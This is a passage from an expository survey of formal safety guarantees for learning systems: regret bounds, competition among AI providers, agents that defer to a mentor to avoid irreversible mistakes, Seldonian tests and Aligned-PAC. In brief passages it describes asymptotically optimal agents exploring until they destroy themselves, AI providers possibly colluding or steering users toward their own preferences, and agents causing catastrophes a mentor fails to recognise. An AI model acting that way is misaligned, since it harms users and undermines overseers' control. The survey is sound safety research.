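Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. The theorems hold in the limit, and the paper's bounds on the speed of convergence are poor. The weights in the construction illustrate this. Since the firm gains at most $1 and its copies lose at most $2 in total, the k-th trader with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 20th trader with a budget of $1, that is about $6.3 million. If that trader profits from swings between 40 and 60 cents, the price could swing about 31 million times before the trader reached this maximum, and the swings could take any length of time. Most useful traders would be much further down the list, where the maximum is far higher.

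The computation is also far too slow. Each day the algorithm tries sets of prices one after another and checks each set against every assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences the firm trades. For 50 sentences there are about 10¹⁵ assignments.

No finite test can show whether a learner meets the criterion. Exploitation requires unlimited gains, so a trader that has made a million dollars has not yet exploited the market, and a market that no trader has beaten so far may still lose without limit later. Changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether the market meets the criterion.

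A logical inductor also does not act or choose which questions to think about. Accurate beliefs are as useful for a harmful plan as for a good one, so an argument for safety would need a separate theorem about what the system does with its beliefs.

### Regret

No-regret theorems are about choices, and their guarantees hold at finite times. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of N actions and then sees the loss of every action, a number between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

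The multiplicative-weights method, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire studied in 1997 under the name Hedge, keeps the regret low. It gives every action a weight of 1 at the start. In each round it picks an action with probability proportional to its weight, and then multiplies the weight of every action by exp(−η × cost), where η is a step size. Expensive actions gradually lose influence. The expected regret satisfies

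regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

With the best η, the right-hand side equals √(T ln N / 2). For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. With a million actions, the bound rises to only about 0.026 per round.

The proof tracks the total weight W, much as the drift proofs track V. Let L be the learner's total expected loss and L* the total loss of the best action. By Hoeffding's lemma, each round multiplies W by at most exp(−η × expected loss + η²/8), so after T rounds W is at most N exp(−ηL + η²T/8). But W is at least the weight of the best action, which is exp(−ηL*). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound.

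The proof makes no assumption about where the costs come from. An opponent who knows the learner's probabilities can even choose the costs, as long as the opponent cannot foresee the learner's random draws. These draws are the only randomness, and their effect is small. In the example, the actual regret is at most 0.023 per round with probability 95%.

Low regret does not guarantee good outcomes. If every available action is harmful, a learner with no regret is harmful too. Regret also ignores how a different choice in an early round might have changed later losses, so it can hide the damage from an irreversible mistake.

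### When every player has low regret

In a game, each player's loss depends on what the others do. If every player has low regret, the frequencies of their joint actions come close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint outcomes in which no player can lower its expected loss by committing to a fixed action before the outcome is drawn.

The proof is short. If everyone repeats what they did in one of the T past rounds, picked at random, each player's expected cost is its average cost over those rounds. If a player instead commits to a fixed action, its expected cost is what that action would have cost on average against the others' actual play. Committing therefore lowers the player's expected cost by at most its regret per round. So if nobody's regret exceeds 0.011 per round, nobody can gain more than 0.011 by committing to a fixed action.

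A coarse correlated equilibrium can be wasteful. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example with four players who each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5. A player's cost is the number of players on its resource. If everyone picks a different resource, each player's cost is 1. If the players instead cycle through all outcomes in which they use only the even or only the odd resources, with two players on one resource and one on each of the other two, each player's average cost is 1.5. A player that always used the same resource, such as 0, would share it with an average of one other player in half of the rounds and have it alone in the rest, so its average cost would also be 1.5. No player has any regret, yet each player's average cost is 50% higher than necessary. Play also never settles on one outcome, since only the average over time has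 to approach equilibrium.

### From low regret to low total cost

Roughgarden's theorem limits this waste for games that have a property called smoothness. Let C(s) be the total cost of an outcome s, and let s* be the best outcome. Imagine that each player in turn switches to its part of s* while the others carry on as in s. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the costs of the switching players, added up, are always at most

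λ C(s*) + μ C(s)

In other words, no player's switch can be ruined too badly by what the others are doing.

If μ is below 1, the bound on waste follows quickly. A player with low regret pays on average at most a little more than it would have paid by always playing its part of s*. Adding this up over k players, each with regret at most R per round, and applying smoothness gives

average cost ≤ λ C(s*) + μ × average cost + kR

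The average cost is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ) times the best possible cost, plus kR/(1 − μ). The ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the best possible cost is called the price of anarchy. Economists and computer scientists had already proved many upper bounds on this ratio for Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Roughgarden showed that any such bound with a smoothness proof also holds unchanged for players who only have low regret. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) adds that for an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε, the bound worsens only by an amount proportional to ε.

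The standard example is a congestion game, in which drivers choose routes and the time on each road is ax + b when x drivers use it, with a and b at least zero. Suppose x drivers use a road in outcome s, and x* drivers use it in the best outcome. A driver who switches to its best route finds at most x + 1 drivers on the road, including itself. The road therefore adds at most (a(x + 1) + b)x* to the sum in the definition of smoothness. For all whole numbers y and z of zero or more,

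y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²

With y = x* and z = x, the road adds at most 5/3 of its total cost in the best outcome plus 1/3 of its total cost in s. Summing this bound over all the roads shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The ratio is therefore at most (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

Suppose ten drivers each choose among ten routes on 10,000 days, and no trip ever takes more than an hour. If they all use multiplicative weights, each has an expected regret of at most 39 seconds a day. Their average travel time is then at most 2.5 times the best possible average, plus about 58 seconds.

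The factor of 2.5 cannot be improved in general. Suppose three drivers are arranged in a circle, and each has a main road and a side road. The time on each road equals the number of drivers on it. Each driver can take either their own two roads or the other two drivers' main roads and the next driver's side road. If all three use their own roads, each trip takes 2. If all three take the other option, every main road carries two drivers and every side road one, so each trip takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A driver who switched back alone would share their main road with two others and their side road with one, so the trip would still take 3 + 2 = 5. Since no driver gains by switching, all three can keep taking the longer routes forever without any regret, at 2.5 times the best possible travel time.

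Some games are not smooth. In Roughgarden's example, players build the links of a network, and everyone's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected. Two outcomes can each give a connected network while a mixture of them does not, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. The same problem would arise wherever individually reasonable choices combine to cause a catastrophe, which is the most important case for safety.

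### Competition among AI providers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, proved a theorem of this general form for a user who has access to AI systems from several providers. The user must choose an action whose value depends on facts that nobody observes directly. The user and the AI systems each have some information about these facts, and the systems may know things the user does not. Each provider designs its system to steer the user toward what the provider prefers, as measured by its own utility function, which gives every combination of action and facts a value between 0 and 1. The setting resembles debate between AIs, except that the providers care about what the user does, not about winning the argument.

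The central assumption, called market alignment, is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and every set of facts. No single provider's utility has to be close to the user's. For example, a doctor might consult several medical AIs, each biased toward the drugs of the company that sponsors it. If every relevant drug company sponsors one, the biases can cancel in the average.

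In the simplest version of the theorem, the user evaluates every system and then uses only the one that serves her best. In every Nash equilibrium among the providers, she gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, minus 2ε. If a perfectly aligned provider would give her 0.90 and ε is 0.03, she gets at least 0.84.

To prove this, suppose she got less. Any provider could then switch to the system that a perfectly aligned provider would offer, and she would choose it. In equilibrium no provider gains from this switch, so the weighted average of the providers' utilities does not rise. But that average is within ε of her utility (apart from the constant) both before and after the switch, so she gains at most 2ε, which contradicts the supposition. Like Roughgarden's proof, the argument works by adding up the effects of a single switch by each player.

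In two other versions the user talks to all the systems. The first guarantees the same result if a single aligned provider could lead her to exactly the best action. The second requires that she can learn only roughly how good each action is, but she must also report her beliefs honestly and choose with some randomness. Its bound is very weak, since with ten possible actions it takes more than 10²⁶ rounds of conversation for the bound on the loss, leaving aside the 2ε, to fall to 0.25.

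Whether real providers satisfy market alignment is an empirical question, and Collina and colleagues tested a version of it. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, representing the user, and under 100 rewordings of it, representing the providers. The best weighted combination of the rewordings had about 52% less squared error than the best single one. When the target was real people's film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on the type of weights. A plain average did worse than the best single rewording on the film ratings, so the choice of weights matters. Combinations of models also matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

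These results support the idea that a combination of models can be a better match than any single model in the group. However, they measure average error over a set of questions, while the theorem limits the largest error over all actions and facts. A combination could do well on average and still be badly wrong in a rare, important case.

Collina and colleagues also give a reason why market alignment might arise by itself. If every provider aims for the user's utility and misses independently and at random, the errors cancel out as the number of providers grows. But with 10 actions, 100 possible sets of facts and ε = 0.1, their formula requires 530 providers for 95% confidence. Real providers are few, and their errors are unlikely to be independent because they train on similar data. If all of them want users to spend more time with AI, for instance, no weighted average removes that shared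 preference.

The theorem also assumes that the providers have reached a Nash equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute. Low regret would lead them only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which Collina and colleagues' theorem does not cover. A Nash equilibrium also does not rule out collusion, because it guarantees only that no provider can gain by changing its strategy alone. In simulated markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most markets the user gained significantly when a second provider was added. These markets were tiny, though, with three to five possible states of the world and three to nine actions.

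### What an outsider can check

Regret is a functional property, since it depends only on a player's choices and their costs. A mathematician can prove a bound on it for the algorithm, as with multiplicative weights, or an auditor can calculate it from a log of past rounds without knowing how the player works. Roughgarden's theorem applies in both cases because it doesn't depend on how the player achieves low regret. An auditor could use it for neural networks or people whose learning rule nobody has analysed.

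Calculating regret from a log also requires the losses that the other actions would have caused, which are often unknown. A company can see how users responded to the model it released, but not how they would have responded to another one. It can estimate the missing losses by sometimes choosing at random, but this takes more rounds and means deliberately making some poor choices. Measured regret also covers only the rounds in the log, so a player with low measured regret but no proved bound may do worse in later rounds.

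The only way to establish that a forecaster is a logical inductor is to prove it from the forecaster's construction. A tester can run a chosen set of betting strategies against a real forecaster, as the betting monitor does with certificates, and a strategy that makes a lot of money exposes a pattern in the forecaster's errors. But this tests only a finite condition with a small number of traders, so the theorems about convergence, calibration and self-trust do not follow from it.

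The conditions for alignment through competition are harder to check than low regret. An auditor would need to know how much each provider values every action under every set of facts, and whether any provider could gain by releasing a different model. Collina and colleagues leave open how to test whether an existing group of models satisfies market alignment.

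## Learning with a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

A learner can make an irreversible mistake and still have low regret, because regret compares it with the best fixed action on the same history, which includes the mistake's effects. To count such mistakes, a theorem must compare the learner's whole run with the run a good policy would have had from the same start. Trial and error alone cannot guarantee success by that standard.

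Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a minimal example with two possible worlds. In the first, action A gives a reward of 1 in every round, while action B leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever whatever the learner does next. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The learner cannot tell the worlds apart before its first action, so in at least one of them it falls into the trap with a probability of at least 50%. Its expected regret in that world is at least about 500 over 1,000 rounds and grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

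Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the world has no traps, by assuming that someone returns the learner to the start after each attempt, or by judging the learner only from its present position. By the last standard, a learner in a trap is doing well, since no policy could do better from there. All three approaches can make sense for a simulator, but not for a surgical robot, which cannot restart an operation.

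### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best attainable from its present position, so past mistakes do not count against it. Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that in a dangerous world such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, with probability 1.

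Under the theorem, any event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. Anything with much power over the real world has ways to destroy itself, so Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They assume only that the agent's prospects do not approach the maximum possible reward forever.

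The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Suppose the agent has endless chances to jump off a roof but jumps only five times. A second environment could be identical except that a sixth jump brings maximal reward forever. The agent would have the same experience there, so it would also stop after five jumps, even though jumping again would always be optimal. This contradicts asymptotic optimality, so the agent must keep jumping for as long as it can. If each jump has at least some fixed chance of killing the agent, one eventually will, with probability 1.

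An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs need not explore forever. In one of the paper's examples, the first action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% chance to the date never coming, and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But after a failed attempt in round 100, the chance that the second action will ever give a reward is 1 in 103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore stops trying it, and may miss the higher reward. An agent that stops exploring gives up asymptotic optimality, so a safe agent needs some weaker guarantee.

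Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor do its exploring. Mentee tends to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does, and otherwise it maximises expected reward. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Its probability of handing over control tends to zero, because its initial uncertainty is finite and it cannot keep learning a fixed amount from the mentor forever. In 20 simulated runs on a grid where each cell held a trap with probability 20%, Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps. It earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents and more than its mentor, which avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. However, the theorem guarantees only safe exploration, and Mentee can still walk into a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

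### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address that gap with an agent that is cautious about its own beliefs. The agent has a posterior over world-models, which predict observations and rewards from the history so far. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among the selected models is best.

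The agent keeps a second posterior over the policies that the mentor might be following. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it samples one world-model and one mentor policy from its posteriors and calculates how well that policy would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Suppose the agent in Kosoy's two-world example is 90% confident that A is the safe action. An agent that maximises expected reward takes A and accepts a 10% risk of ruin. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 does the same, because its most probable model has a probability of 90%, which is enough to exceed β. With β = 0.95, the agent has to keep both models. Each action is fatal in one of them, so both actions have a worst-case value of zero and the agent asks the mentor. The mentor takes A and a reward of 1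 arrives. That reward is impossible under the second model, so the agent drops that model. Action A now has a worst-case value of 1, and the agent never asks again.

Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the agent's expected future reward is in the long run at least the mentor's from the same position, and that the probability of asking tends to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, in a round when the mentor is not acting, is at most

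(1 − β)/w

Here w is the prior probability of a "doom model", which matches the true world exactly until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If w is one in a million, β must be within 10⁻⁸ of 1 to keep the risk below 1%.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, as the control certificates do. One divided by the posterior probability of the true world-model is never negative, and its expected next value equals its present value. So the chance that the posterior of the truth ever falls to 1/k of its prior is at most 1/k. Until the event happens, the doom model fits every observation as well as the truth does, so its posterior changes by the same factor. It therefore stays above 1 − β forever, except with probability at most (1 − β)/w. The models the agent leaves out have a total probability below 1 − β, so it always keeps the doom model. In that model, causing the event has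 zero value, so the agent either finds something better to do or asks the mentor.

The theorem assumes that the agent's models include both the true world and the doom model. They include the doom model if they cover everything computable within certain limits of time and memory, and if a program can recognise the event within slightly tighter limits. Actual rewards must also stay above some positive minimum. The performance results require, in addition, that the mentor's true policy be among those the agent considers. The theorem does not restrict the mentor, so it rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor would not cause it either.

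Developers do not need to describe the event for the theorem to hold, which is its main attraction. But they cannot calculate w for a catastrophe nobody has thought of, so they cannot say how large β has to be. The protection also covers only the first occurrence of an event. A second accident of the same kind counts as a separate event, with its own doom model and probably a smaller w. The theorem applies equally to good and bad novelties, so a very pessimistic agent would also avoid being the first to do something useful.

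A simpler design would let the agent act while a person watches and intervenes. Cohen and Hutter object that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous series of actions, even one that the mentor would never take. Their agent avoids this problem if a program can recognise, within the same limits, actions that the mentor would never take. As β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take such an action.

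Cohen and Hutter argue that their agent could outperform its mentor, which would give developers a reason to use it instead of training a system to imitate the mentor. They say that people often miss patterns that the evidence supports with 99% confidence, and that even a 99% pessimistic agent could use these patterns. They proved that the agent departs from its mentor in a small case where the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 0.5. In the long run, the agent picks the first action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. For complex worlds, they offer only informal arguments.

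Computation is a harder problem. Developers can be confident that the true world is among the models if they include every model a computer could approximate, but then calculating the posterior is hopeless. Cohen and Hutter reply that practical approximations may preserve the results and would improve with any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning. Their performance results also hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor or stop asking for help.

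### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy obtained explicit rates by assuming that the world is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The learner starts with N equally likely hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes both the world and the advisor, Kosoy's term for the mentor.

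The advisor must be "ε-sane" under every hypothesis. This means that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value, such as entering a trap, and that in every state there is some long-run optimal action it takes with probability greater than ε.

Under the first condition, any action the advisor might take is safe, so the advisor's behaviour is evidence about traps. The learner draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds before drawing again. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If not, it delegates to the advisor. In the example with two worlds, neither action passes this check at first, so the learner delegates. When the advisor takes A, that choice alone rules out the second world.

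A learner that kept every unlikely hypothesis might delegate far too often, so Kosoy's learner discards any hypothesis whose posterior probability falls below a threshold η. The probability that it ever discards the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1).

The bound on delegations comes from counting information. The learner delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so it gains information at least proportional to ηε, on average, from each delegation. It can gain at most ln N in total, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional to (ln N)/(ηε). With 100 hypotheses, η = 0.0001 and ε = 0.1, the chance of discarding the truth is at most 1%, but the bound on delegations is about 1.2 million. The learner may need far fewer; in the example, it needed one.

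The bounds on regret and delegations depend on the horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds that matter when the discount factor is γ. The bound on average regret per round is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the horizon, while the bound on the number of delegations is proportional to it. A horizon 10,000 times longer therefore makes the regret bound ten times smaller and allows ten times as many delegations. Both bounds also grow at least as fast as N to the power 1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so a hundred times as many hypotheses makes them at least a thousand times larger.

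In this theorem, the learner approaches the best possible policy, not just the advisor's. It can do this because the advisor sometimes takes an optimal action, and the learner finds out which action that is. An advisor who picks at random among the safe actions is good enough.

The guarantee assumes that the advisor never makes a fatal mistake. A person who makes one in a million actions violates this assumption. If the mistake happens while the learner is delegating to the advisor, it does immediate harm. The learner also takes it as proof that the fatal action is safe, and so rules out the true hypothesis. Testing cannot entirely rule out such mistakes. It also cannot show that one of the N hypotheses is true, although an observation that contradicts all of them would show that none is.

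### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replaced the list of possible worlds with an assumption about similar situations. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

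They require this total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. A small average regret would not be enough, because small risks add up over many rounds. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality people observe only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. Its only feedback is what the mentor does when asked.

The assumption about similarity is called local generalization. Let x and x′ be two situations, described as points in a space of n dimensions. Let π(x) be the mentor's action in x, and let μ(x, a) be the payoff of action a in x. There must be some number L such that, for all x and x′,

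|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

So if the learner copies what the mentor did in a slightly different situation, the added risk is at most L times the distance.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if a learner's requests become rare as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. In their construction, situations are random points between 0 and 1, a range divided into many short sections. Each section has its own safe action, which the learner can discover only by asking there. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 requests, with L = 1. A wrong action adds at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe. But the learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and its chance of surviving all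 million rounds is about 1 in 75,000.

The learner therefore also needs to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, rules of the form "yes above some threshold" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule gives yes for a small number and no for a larger one. If the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires that, for some fixed σ, no set of situations is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If an opponent can choose the situations freely, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is right.

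The algorithm runs a version of Hedge, the multiplicative-weights method, to propose an action based on the mentor's past answers. The learner then looks for an earlier request in which the mentor chose that same action in a situation within some distance of the current one. If there is none, it asks the mentor.

Suppose a medical system recommends either a biopsy or no treatment based only on the size of a spot on an X-ray, and the distance limit is 0.2 mm. The doctor has recommended no treatment for a 3.0 mm spot and a biopsy for an 8.0 mm spot. For a new 3.1 mm spot, Hedge selects no treatment. The earlier no-treatment case is only 0.1 mm away, so the system recommends no treatment. If Hedge had selected a biopsy, the nearest biopsy case would have been 4.9 mm away, and the system would have referred the case to the doctor.

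The safety proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the risk each one adds. If L is 0.01 per millimetre, an action the system takes without asking adds at most 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to the risk, even when the doctor would have chosen differently. If the system makes at most 20 such mistakes, the total added risk is at most 4%. Correct proposals that led to a request for the same action are always more than 0.2 mm apart, so for spots of up to 20 mm, unfamiliar cases lead to at most 100 requests for each of the two actions, plus one for each wrong proposal.

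With a suitable distance limit, regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of requests grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. The share of rounds in which the learner asks therefore also tends to zero. In one dimension with a million rounds, the two expressions equal 0.01 and 100,000, before multiplying by constants.

These guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor runs a small risk in every round, that risk accumulates too, and a learner that matches the mentor is no safer. Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. An auditor can test how safe a mentor is, but mostly in ordinary situations, while the learner asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

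### High reward as well as safety

Avoiding catastrophe does not make a system useful, and the 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn high rewards in a world with irreversible actions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can. Their theorem compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same start, without resets. Kosoy's theorem requires a finite number of states, but theirs allows infinitely many, which matters because a real system rarely sees exactly the same state twice.

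Local generalization now applies to how the world changes. If the learner copies the mentor's action from a similar state instead of taking the mentor's action for the current state, the probability of moving to any given set of states may change by at most L times the distance between the two states. The learner must still know a simple enough class of policies that contains the mentor's.

The proof relies on the learner never seeing payoffs. Its behaviour therefore does not depend on them, so its safety bound holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving to various states. The bound then implies that the learner is about as likely as the mentor to be in any given set of states at any time. If these probabilities differ by at most 0.001 and the reward per round is at most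 1, being in worse states reduces the learner's total reward over 10,000 rounds by at most 10. Each wrong action reduces it by at most 1 more.

Total regret and the number of requests both grow in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, so their averages per round tend to zero. But they do so extremely slowly when there are many dimensions:

| Dimensions | Averages per round shrink as | How much longer a run must be to halve them |
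|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 2 | T^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| 10 | T^(−1/22) | 4.2 million times |
| 100 | T^(−1/202) | 6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

This is because the learner may have to ask the mentor in every region of the space. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving it an initial set of examples so that it would not need to.

Another difficulty is the measure of similarity, since a spot of 3.1 mm might be far more dangerous than one of 3.0 mm. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the two cases would then place them far apart, and that the learner does not need to know this description or L. It only needs to measure how far a new case is from the nearest relevant earlier one. But that measurement has to reflect the better description, so the difficulty passes to the detector of unfamiliar situations, which the theorem assumes is perfect. Testers can estimate a real detector's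 error rate on known kinds of unfamiliar input, but the theorem does not quantify how much safety is lost when the detector errs.

Some of the other assumptions are easier to check than others. A mathematician can prove that a class of policies has finite VC dimension. If no policy in the class fits all the mentor's answers, the mentor's policy is outside the class, but even if one does fit, the mentor's policy may still be outside. Checking L directly requires the probabilities of rare disasters, which can at best be estimated with a simulator. The number of requests is easy to read from a log.

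The algorithm is also too slow for practical use, because it must keep a weight for every policy in a large finite set that approximates the whole class. With VC dimension 10 and an approximation error of 0.001, the 2024 paper's upper bound on the size of this set is about 10⁴⁶ policies. Some known methods avoid listing such a set, but Plaut and colleagues leave applying those methods here to future work.

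## Testing a trained system on requirements it has not seen

The algorithms that ask a mentor for help are safe because of how they learn. A simpler approach is to train a system in whatever way works best, test it on data that had no influence on its training, and release it only if it passes. The guarantee comes from the test, so it holds for any training method and for neural networks of any size. However, it covers only the requirements and situations the testers sample from.

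### Seldonian algorithms

In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, gave this approach a general form. They called it Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is above zero when a system is unacceptable, and a small probability of failure δ. If an algorithm a produces the system a(D) from data D, it must satisfy

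P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test. It uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on g that is too low with probability at most δ. If this bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". An unacceptable system has g above zero, so the algorithm can return one only if the bound is too low, which happens with probability at most δ.

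Without such a test, even a simple method with unlimited data can behave badly. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two groups of job applicants with average aptitudes of 1 and −1. Each applicant's résumé score is their aptitude plus random noise. The line that predicts aptitude with the least squared error predicts two-thirds of the résumé score, so its average predictions for the two groups are 2/3 and −2/3. On average, it underrates the first group by 1/3 and overrates the second by 1/3, however much data there is.

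A Seldonian algorithm can limit this kind of difference. Standard methods, applied to the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicted university grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Thomas and colleagues' Seldonian algorithm kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other with a probability of about 95%. They also simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such doses in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data.

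The 95% probability for the student grades is approximate because the test treats averages as normally distributed, which is not exactly true. An exact test needs much more data. Bounding a harm rate near 1% to the same precision, with δ = 5%, takes about 56 times as many examples with Hoeffding's inequality as with Student's t-test, the usual approximate method. But the approximation can fail badly when harm is rare. If a system harms 1% of its users, a sample of 100 users includes no harm with probability 37%, and the t-test then gives an upper bound of zero.

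*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. A cost model, which is a network trained on human judgments, scores how harmful each response is, and the test checks whether the average cost is below a limit. In 30 runs with δ = 10%, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model, which gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10%. Every candidate passed, so the experiment shows that the candidates were good but leaves open whether the test would reject a bad one.

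The theorem limits only the average score from the cost model. This average leaves out any harm the cost model fails to detect, and many harmless responses can offset a few terrible ones. The theorem also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

### A population of requirements

A Seldonian test protects only against the undesirable behaviours that someone has listed. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua treat the listed requirements as a sample from a larger population, and ask whether a system that meets the requirements it trained on also meets the rest. They call their framework Aligned-PAC, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theory of how learning carries over from seen to unseen examples.

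The main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. People often roll slowly through stop signs, so a faithful imitation would too. The average loss also gives almost no weight to rare hazards. Suppose that one moment in 10,000 involves a hazard and that the system assigns a 50% probability to hitting it. With the usual logarithmic loss, this adds 0.69 to the loss at that moment but only 0.00007 to the average. Predicting more accurately where people drive on a wide road could lower the average by 0.01, which is more than 140 times as much, so a system can get a better score despite being more dangerous.

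Engineers deal with this by writing many separate requirements. In Aligned-PAC, each requirement (or "proxy") is a triple (ℓ, 𝒟, τ). The loss ℓ measures one aspect of behaviour, 𝒟 is the distribution of situations in which that aspect matters, and τ is the highest acceptable average loss. One requirement might limit the imitation loss on ordinary roads, and another the probability of a collision in hazardous situations. If 𝒯 is the distribution over all requirements, the aim is to find a system h that minimises

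P(the average of ℓ(h, x) over 𝒟 exceeds τ), for (ℓ, 𝒟, τ) drawn at random from 𝒯

Exceeding a requirement gives the system no extra credit, so smoother driving on wide roads cannot make up for hitting obstacles.

### Estimating the gap

One way to test a system is to compare how well it does on the training requirements with how well it does on the whole population of requirements. For each requirement, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a penalty, which is the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not. The mis-alignment gap is the average penalty over the population minus the average penalty over the training requirements. A large gap means the system does much worse on the population than on the training requirements. A small gap does not by itself show that the system meets the requirements, since a system that violates every requirement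 equally has no gap.

The simplest estimate uses N requirements from each of the two groups, with k fresh examples for each requirement. It is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if N is 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k is 1/ε, both rounded up. For ε = δ = 0.01, the estimate needs about 479,000 new requirements and 96 million examples in total. Even this is not very precise, because a system that exceeds every threshold by 0.1 has an average penalty of only 0.01.

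The number of examples grows as 1/ε³ because small samples make the penalty look too large. If the true loss is exactly at the threshold, the measured loss will sometimes be above it by chance, which produces a penalty. Measured losses below the threshold cannot cancel this, since the penalty is never negative. A better method measures most requirements with very few examples and uses larger samples on a few of them to estimate the correction for this overestimate. The number of examples it needs grows only as (1/ε²) ln(1/δ).

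Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, because it takes about 1/ε² tosses to tell apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by ε. The number of new requirements has to grow at the same rate, even if we know the system's exact loss on each one.

The upper and lower bounds match only in how fast they grow. For ε = δ = 0.01, the proved minimum is about 240 new requirements, far below 479,000. The better method's constants are also so large that, at this δ, it is guaranteed to need fewer examples than the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015.

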